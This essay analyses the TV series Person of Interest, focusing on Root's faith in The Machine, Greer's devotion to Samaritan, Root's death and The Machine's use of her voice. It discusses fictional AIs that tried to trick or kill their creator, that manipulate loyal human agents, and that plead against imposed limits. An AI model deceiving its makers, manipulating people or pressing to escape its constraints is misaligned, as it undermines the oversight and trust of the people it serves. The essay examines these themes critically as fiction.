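"/" makes the request harder to understand. In that episode, The Machine wanted Root to save one man even though Samaritan's chip was at stake. Perhaps it distinguished between the innocent Wells and the corrupt McCourt. Or perhaps it had run out of better options by April. In that case, its respect for a single life has limits, and Finch had good reason to fear it.

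### Forty-three versions

In "Prophets", early in season 4, Finch tells Root why he fears The Machine. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5* quotes his speech. He says he built 43 versions of it, and all but one tried to trick or kill him. He could control the last one only by crippling it. Now it has a voice and a memory, he says, and "it terrifies me".

The A.V. Club described Finch and Root as a "recovering" creator turned skeptic and a "recovering" psychopath turned disciple. Acker said that autumn that Root still believed "the Machine can do no wrong". When Gizmodo's interviewer asked whether the Machine could ever go too far for Root, Acker said only that this would be exciting to explore. Finch at least has evidence for his skepticism, though most of it concerns the versions he destroyed. The surviving version has had many chances to hurt him since and has mostly protected him.

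Nolan told Gizmodo Australia in 2016 that Root and Finch's argument about freeing The Machine is really about self-determination and whether artificial minds deserve the same treatment as human ones. That covers Root's original complaint well, but it leaves out much of what divides them after McCourt. Someone could believe that The Machine deserves its freedom and still refuse to shoot a congressman for it. Root tends to act as if anyone who cares about The Machine must also do what it wants.

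### Greer's god

Greer came to his faith differently. Nolan explained in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest’s Creators Had To Fight For The Show* (2014) that Greer grew up in England during the Blitz, joined MI6 and decided after the Cold War that "humans make terrible rulers". Root had decided that people were bad code. Both had seen people behave terribly and concluded that something other than people should be in charge.

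Greer promises a system that "not only listens but obeys" to Senator Ross Garrison, who is helping to bring Samaritan into government, but he doesn't mean it. When Samaritan comes online and asks for his commands, he says it is the other way around and asks for its commands. He also tells Finch that "your god, and mine" are about to do battle. He seems to recognize Root as a fellow believer, and when she corners him in the season 3 episode "Allegiance", he offers her a place on his team.

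Patheos' *God and “Person of Interest’s” Harold Finch Seem to Agree* (2016) calls Greer Samaritan's "primary acolyte", the phrase Plageman had used for Root a few weeks earlier. It quotes Greer's last argument with Finch, in the next-to-last episode, ".exe". Finch is trying to release a virus that will destroy both AIs. Greer tells him that Samaritan has improved food distribution and health screening, and that it is building an ark for a coming flood. When Finch asks who gets left behind, Greer answers, "Those that cannot adapt."

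Greer then has himself and Finch locked in a room while Samaritan sucks the air out. He means to die so that Finch will die too, but Finch escapes. WhatCulture's *10 Best Person Of Interest Episodes* points out that Greer spent his last breaths praising Samaritan when he could have been stopping Finch.

Viewers can easily tell which AI deserves loyalty, but the agents see much less of the story. Greer and Root each serve an AI that makes excellent predictions, and each is willing to die for it. Nolan said Samaritan's side was organized much like Finch's, with assets recruited by a machine "that knows them better than anyone else does". An AI that knows you that well could presumably find reasons to serve it that you would accept. In Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet* (2015), Nolan described both AIs as "manipulating small teams of loyalist humans".

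".exe" suggests that Root would have served Samaritan if Finch had never built The Machine. The Machine shows Finch a simulation of that world, in which she works for Greer and Samaritan and is assigned to deal with Garrison, who has stopped cooperating. The Machine was facing destruction at the time, so it had a motive to make itself look indispensable. But the simulation is easy to believe, because the Root of season 1 wanted a perfect mind to serve and didn't mind killing people.

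Root has one clue that the Machine isn't just using her, and Greer has no such clue about Samaritan. The Machine keeps asking her to do things she doesn't want to do, such as sparing Hersh and saving Wells, while Samaritan mostly confirms what Greer already thought about people. An AI that only wanted to use Root could have let her go on killing. This isn't conclusive, because a patient deceiver might begin with good deeds to win her trust. It also helps little in McCourt's case, where the Machine's earlier good deeds had already made Shaw willing to go along with a murder.

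Finch's doubt helps more. When Root can't understand why The Machine has sent her to Wells, she asks Finch, who doesn't worship it, and he explains why it cares. Greer has nobody like Finch. His operatives normally kill themselves to avoid capture, which suggests that his organization leaves little room for argument. But doubt can also do harm, as the McCourt episode shows.

Root's love for Shaw is a less reliable check on her faith. It gives her something to want besides The Machine's success, and she struggles when The Machine orders her to stop looking for Shaw. In season 5 she gets a message to Shaw through a channel that Samaritan uses, which moves Shaw to escape. But The Machine's missions led Root to that channel, so she doesn't have to choose between Shaw and The Machine there. Love can also be a weakness, since Decima captured Finch by going after Grace. Nolan told Gizmodo Australia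 that the romance "wasn't necessarily part of the plan" and grew out of the actors' chemistry, so the writers probably didn't design it as a counterweight to her faith.

### False gods

Religious critics have objected to the worship more than to The Machine. Sandra Miesel, a medievalist, wrote in Catholic World Report's *Who watches the watchers?* (2016) that some characters treat the AIs as deities, which they "manifestly are not", because those characters lack knowledge of God. She describes Samaritan as Greer's "false god". But she is fond of The Machine, which she thinks learns to love people as individuals and ends the series as "a sort of electronic angel". She also admires the team for sparing McCourt, though she admits that lives were lost as a result.

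Albert Shepherd was more severe in First Things' *The Machine of the Knowledge of Good and Evil* (2014), written before season 4. He describes Root, without naming her, as The Machine's prophet, and he considers Finch's reply to the idea of a perfect machine ruler central to the show: "I would beware of false idols." Finch was talking about Samaritan, but Shepherd applies the warning to mass surveillance in general, which he says promises safety in return for a faith that people owe only to God. That would count against The Machine too, since it watches everybody. The later seasons present The Machine much more favorably than his reading suggests, and TV Obsessive concluded that the story expresses belief in "a just and loving god".

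The academic critics Anand, Nair and Basu take the comparison with God more literally, arguing in *Artificial Ascendancy* that both AIs come to resemble the God of classical theism, a perfect and unchanging being who depends on nothing else for existence. The Machine doesn't fit this description well, even as a symbol, because Finch built it, it learns constantly, and it makes mistakes. Greer makes a better comparison in "Deus Ex Machina" when he predicts that within twenty years life will resemble the Greek myths, with superintelligent beings using human agents "to meddle in our affairs". The Greek gods were powerful but often unjust, so anyone who served one had reason to be careful.

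Root isn't careful, and The Machine benefits from that. TV Obsessive thinks The Machine disagrees with much of her outlook but sees no need for her zealotry "to go to waste". The reviewer suspects that The Machine partly wants to make her a better person, partly wants a follower who will do what the others won't, and partly wants a real connection with someone. I see no reason to doubt this, but the desire for such a follower should worry anyone who thinks of The Machine as purely kind.

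Michelle Parke's conference talk connects Root's references to a deity with both faith and technological dependence, and season 4 shows how the two can reinforce each other. Root seldom hears from The Machine by then, yet she has to persuade the others that it is still protecting them. Acker told TVLine that Root trusts it to have a master plan "because that's kind of the only way to go on".

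## Why does The Machine take Root's voice, and is it still Root?

Despite her trust in a master plan, Root dies in the show's 100th episode, "The Day the World Went Away" (May 31, 2016). Soon afterwards, The Machine calls Finch in her voice. Jonathan Nolan says that Root has become The Machine, but the events on screen support a more modest reading, that The Machine can imitate Root very well and misses the real Root.

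### The hundredth episode

Finch has rebuilt The Machine but wants to keep it a closed system, which limits what it can do without him. Root tells him this will make them "the most principled corpses in Potter's field". According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *The Day the World Went Away*, she also tells him that The Machine has no name and no voice because he always thought he might have to kill it again. Finch answers, "I imagined one day that it might wish to choose one for itself." He then locks the system anyway, which leaves The Machine free to choose a voice but very little else.

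The next number is Finch's. He has gone back to a café where he once took Grace on a date, and Samaritan has started searching old surveillance footage and found him. Carl Elias, a mob boss who has become an ally, hides him in a housing project. Samaritan's operatives kill Elias and take Finch to Greer, who says that Samaritan wants him alive and working for it. Root and Shaw rescue him, and Shaw stays behind to hold off the pursuers while Root drives him away.

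In the car, Root and Finch have their old argument for the last time. TV Insider's *Person of Interest's Amy Acker on Root's New Beginning* quotes much of it. Root says that Finch guided her out of the dark, but that they won't win his way, and that he will know what to do when the time comes. Finch thinks they have already lost. She also tells him that the dead aren't really gone, and that "as long as the Machine lives, we can never die." During the argument she stands up through the sunroof, steers with one foot and blows up the car behind them. Samaritan has posted a sniper, Jeff Blackwell, further along the route. He fires at Finch, Root swerves, and the bullet hits her.

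The police arrest Finch at a roadblock and send Root to the hospital. The episode never shows her death, and Doux Reviews wondered whether the writers wanted viewers to learn of it through her own voice. An FBI agent questions Finch, who ignores him and talks to Samaritan through the security camera. Finch says he is going to kill it and has only to decide "how many of my own rules I'm willing to break". Then a payphone rings, and The Machine speaks to him in Root's voice. He asks whether it can get him out. "You created me; I can do anything you want me to," it replies, and it cuts the power and frees several hundred prisoners along with him. Outside, Reese realizes that Finch's number came up because Finch was the perpetrator.

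Before Finch locked the system, Root had given The Machine the ability to defend itself, but only Finch could activate it. Her death persuades him after her arguments had failed. It proves that Samaritan will kill the team if it can, but Finch never doubted that, so AfterEllen's *Person of Interest recap (5.09 & 5.10)* goes too far in calling her death "searing proof that she was right". Finch was afraid of what The Machine might do without limits, and its first act on his new terms releases hundreds of prisoners. Nolan seems about right that the story challenges Finch's philosophy without showing it to be wrong.

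Finch doesn't lift every limit at once, either. In the next episode, "Synecdoche", The Machine is still pleading with him. The Workprint's *'Person of Interest': "Synecdoche" Review* (2016) transcribes its complaint that it watches millions of people repeat the same mistakes and could help so many, "and yet you shackle me". Finch concedes that his good intentions haven't got them very far. He decides to steal ICE-9, the virus that will destroy both AIs, from a military base. The Machine helps by setting the soldiers against one another, and Finch threatens to move a guard's daughter to the bottom of the heart transplant list.

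### Root's argument for survival

"We can never die" sounds like something people say at funerals, but Root means it literally, and there is an argument behind it. She makes part of it in the car. Nolan filled in more for TV Insider, and The Machine supplies the starting point in the finale, where TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 13* quotes it as saying that to predict people "you have to truly understand them". Put together, it goes like this:

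1. To predict people, The Machine has to understand them, and to do that it builds models of them inside itself.
2. It knows the people it watches most so well that its models of them leave almost nothing out.
3. A model that leaves almost nothing out contains the person.
4. The Machine keeps the model when the body dies, so the person lives on in it.

The first step is reasonable, but predicting a person often requires modeling much less than the whole person. The Machine's simulations in "If-Then-Else" abbreviated the dialogue and still produced a usable plan. A model that can skip what Reese actually says is a good forecasting tool, but it would be a poor way to preserve him.

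The third step is the main problem, even if the model of Root is perfect. The Machine already had the model while she was alive, and in "Synecdoche" it tells Finch that it watched her die 12,483 times in the seconds before she really did. During those seconds, a wounded woman existed alongside thousands of models of her, and nobody would have told her she was safe because the models were fine. Her death didn't change the models, so it is hard to see how it could have turned one of them into her.

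Root might reply that she doesn't much care about being the same individual, as long as the pattern continues. During the gunfight in the parking garage, she tells Shaw that the real world is essentially a simulation anyway, and that even if the two of them aren't real, they "represent a dynamic". Wanting the pattern to continue is coherent, and Alan Sepinwall, in Uproxx's *Did 'Person of Interest' do right by last night's casualty?*, thought the dead Root would take a lot of comfort in the copy, "even if it's not the original her". But on this view Root has died and something like her goes on, which is a different claim from the one she made to Finch.

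If a good enough model contains the person, as Root argues, then The Machine killed her 12,483 times while trying to save her, and the failed runs in "If-Then-Else" killed people too. No one on the show brings this up. If Root is right about the models, The Machine has been sacrificing real people ever since Finch taught it that they aren't chess pieces.

### 99.6 percent

Parke says that The Machine becomes Root "to '99.6%' accuracy". The figure comes from "Synecdoche", and The Workprint and TV Tropes' *Season 5, Episode 11* both transcribe the line as "My approximation of Samantha Groves is 99.6% accurate." The Machine adds that the two are virtually indistinguishable and that it finds comfort in this.

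Parke has the number right, but she draws a stronger conclusion from it than The Machine does. She reads the ending as suggesting that we might use AI to transcend death. The Machine calls what it has of Root an approximation, and it mentions the number while explaining its grief, which would be odd if Root were still there.

It doesn't explain what the 99.6 percent measures. If the figure is the share of Root's choices that The Machine predicts correctly, The Machine would get about one in 250 wrong. After her death, it can no longer check its model against her. Root would have kept changing, as she had for years, and The Machine can only guess how.

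Acker told IGN (2016) that The Machine's imitation of Root was about 99.9 percent accurate. She said the producers intended that nobody could tell the difference "when the Machine decides to be Root". She told TV Insider it was 99 percent accurate and asked "what is that leftover", since The Machine might now say things in Root's voice that Root didn't believe.

Nolan went much further, telling TV Insider that Root gets "uploaded into the Machine and becomes the Machine". But in the same answer he described The Machine as choosing an avatar and "adopting some of her mannerisms, voice, personality", which is much less than an upload. The episodes fit the second description better. Nobody scans Root's brain, and her implant is a receiver. The Machine knows her from years of watching her closely.

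### The voice in the last episodes

In "Synecdoche", Finch drives across the country with The Machine talking to him in the car. Acker told TVLine in *Person Of Interest's Amy Acker* she spoke the lines on set, lying out of sight on the back seat. Finch finds the voice too painful and asks for another, so The Machine tries his old earth science teacher's, which is no better. Finch admits he misses Root's voice, and The Machine goes back to it, purring that he knows how to make a girl feel special.

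The joke is very like Root, but The Workprint's reviewer found the voice calmer and softer than Root's, almost childlike. The switch to the teacher convinced the reviewer that The Machine "isn't Root".

Finch tells The Machine he doesn't expect it to understand the loss of Miss Groves. "But I do understand. I loved her. You taught me how," it answers. It sees thousands of versions of everyone, and it asks him what love is "if not being seen". Finch asks why it chose this voice when it had thousands to choose from. It says Samantha Groves was special because she was capable of terrible things and chose to do good. The show's own explanation for the voice doesn't require Root to have survived.

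The choice of voice is also useful to The Machine. Finch is grieving, and it asks him in his dead friend's voice for the freedom Root always wanted it to have. But it gave up the voice when he objected, which counts against the idea that it was simply manipulating him.

In the next episode, ".exe", The Machine behaves rather unlike Root. Finch needs a spoken password to release the virus. Mark Watches points out that The Machine was nearly certain what he would do and could have enabled the password without him, but left the decision to him. It shows him the lives people would have led if he had never built it. TVmaze's *.exe Recap* describes a world where Nathan Ingram is alive and Finch is uninjured but has never met Grace. The Machine then lets Finch kill it. Acker said that Root's first priority was always to keep The Machine safe. Perhaps Root would have trusted Finch even here, since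 she told him in the car that he would know what to do. Still, you would expect a near-perfect copy of her to resist more.

Shaw first hears the voice in the finale, "return 0" (June 21, 2016), at Root's grave in a potter's field. The headstone has only a number, 050313, which TV Tropes reads as May 3, 2013, the day The Machine first spoke to Root. Somebody has disturbed the grave, and The Machine suspects they were after the implant. The Machine introduces itself to Shaw as "Big sister". According to The Workprint, Shaw replies, "You took her voice."

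Later, while the virus is destroying The Machine, Shaw discovers that her prisoner is Blackwell, the sniper. The Machine stops her from killing him because it has a message for her. It says Shaw always thought something was wrong with her because she doesn't feel things as other people do, but Root "always felt that was what made you beautiful". Root wanted her to know that if she were a shape, she would be a straight line, an arrow. Shaw, who rarely cries, sheds a tear.

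AfterEllen's *Person of Interest recap (5.13)* asks how The Machine passing on a message for Root would differ from a part of Root speaking through The Machine. One difference is that The Machine refers to Root as "she", as it did when it told Finch "I loved her". The recap makes a better point when it says that a virtual Root is about as real to Shaw as anything else, since Shaw spent her captivity in thousands of Samaritan's simulations and shot herself in them rather than kill Root.

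Finch, meanwhile, has been shot in the stomach and is on a Manhattan rooftop, where he plans to give his life to destroy the last copy of Samaritan. The Machine appears to him in Root's form. It has sent him to the wrong roof because it and Reese had agreed to save him. It is losing its memory and struggles to recall the most important thing it has learned about death. It eventually remembers that everyone dies alone, but "if even a single person remembers you, then maybe you never really die".

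This claim is gentler than the one Root made in the car, and much easier to defend. Root thought that people survive because The Machine contains them. Now anyone's memory is enough, and the claim is qualified with a "maybe".

Reese dies sending a copy of The Machine to a satellite, where it destroys Samaritan's copy before returning to Earth. As it starts up in the team's empty subway hideout, a tape plays the speech that opened the season, which The Machine had recorded in Root's voice for its own successor. The "me" in "The only thing left of me is the sound of my voice" is The Machine. When the speech first aired, viewers had no reason to think the speaker was anyone but Root, and Sepinwall took it as a sign that she was the safest member of the team. In TV Insider's *The 'Person of Interest' Bosses on the Series Finale's Farewells*, Nolan compared the new version of The Machine to an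 amnesiac who wakes up and finds notes.

That is hard to reconcile with his other statement in the interview, that "The Machine is still Root". If the new Machine needs a tape to tell it who it was, it is unclear how much of the 99.6 percent came back with it. Nolan thinks Shaw is talking to Root again when she answers the payphone in the last scene. He told TVLine in *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets* that they had filmed dialogue for that moment but cut it because it didn't fit, and that he regretted leaving the point unclear. In the finished episode, Shaw listens, smiles and looks up at a camera.

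### When the writers decided

Nolan says he had this ending in mind for years. He told TV Insider that a person at Comic-Con, three panels earlier, had asked whether The Machine would ever get a voice, and the producers had answered, "You're not going to like it." By then, he said, they had worked out where Root was going and had begun writing her hospital scenes for season 3. That would put the panel in July 2013. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Secrets*, he remembered the answer as "Someday, but you won't like how it happens."

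CinemaBlend's *Person Of Interest 2013 Comic-Con Panel Live Blog* (2013) mentions several questions from that year's panel, including one about why the name Samantha kept coming up, but none about a voice. The entries are short and could easily have omitted one. For now, the 2013 date depends on Nolan's memory.

Acker's account is firmer evidence, but for a later date. Just before Comic-Con in the summer of 2015, the producers needed her to record The Machine's speech for a trailer, so they told her that Root would die. She told IGN that they broke the news kindly, saying "You're becoming a god." The decision was therefore made at least ten months before the episode aired.

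### Another dead lesbian on television

Root died in the spring of 2016, soon after two lesbian characters on other shows, Lexa on *The 100* and Denise on *The Walking Dead*, died that March. Many viewers protested against a pattern known as "Bury Your Gays", which Cameron's *Toxic regulation* (2018) describes as a trope in which queer death serves as a plot device. Root loved Shaw and died one episode after they were reunited. Entertainment Weekly's *Person of Interest death is TV's latest lesbian fatality* (2016) reported her death alongside a complaint from GLAAD, an LGBT media advocacy group, about "deaths that serve no purpose".

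Nolan told the magazine, "Something becomes a trope or a cliché when it's deployed cynically," and said that nothing about Root's death was cynical. Plageman told TVLine that Root and Shaw had a real relationship and that the team would suffer other losses. Acker said that Root's first love was The Machine and that, before the romance began, the writers had already decided that she would die.

These replies clear the writers of chasing ratings or copying other shows, but they barely address viewers' objection to how often these characters die. Root's death adds to that number whatever the writers intended.

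Nolan's other defense was that becoming The Machine is "an evolutionary step" for Root. But that depends on the argument that she survives. If The Machine is only imitating her, she is dead, like Lexa, who also left a digital copy behind. Gizmodo's *Is Killing Lesbians and Turning Them Into Artificial Intelligences the Hot New TV Trend?* noted the resemblance, called Root's fate "a perfect end" and jokingly advised television's lesbians to stock up on bulletproof vests and USB drives.

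Several critics who shared the objection admired the episode anyway. Doux Reviews had been ready to attack it, then decided that Root was a martyr because she died for a being she considered a god and not simply for Finch. Mark Watches thought the death "absolutely qualifies" as an example of the trope but was more complicated than that. Sepinwall stressed that Root chose to take the bullet, whereas Lexa never saw hers coming. AfterEllen was less sure that Root chose it, since she might have been swerving to get out of the way.

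The same reviewer thought this was Root's most fitting end and also "still another Buried Gay". She disliked that the death serves to push a white male lead into action, and said that Reese, whose own story was long over, could have died instead. Her strongest complaint was that Root and Shaw got only about half an episode together outside a simulation. Nolan told TVLine that he would have loved more time with them, and blamed the shortened season and Sarah Shahi's schedule as a mother. Those are fair reasons for a short reunion, but the writers could still have given the couple a quiet hour before the shooting started.
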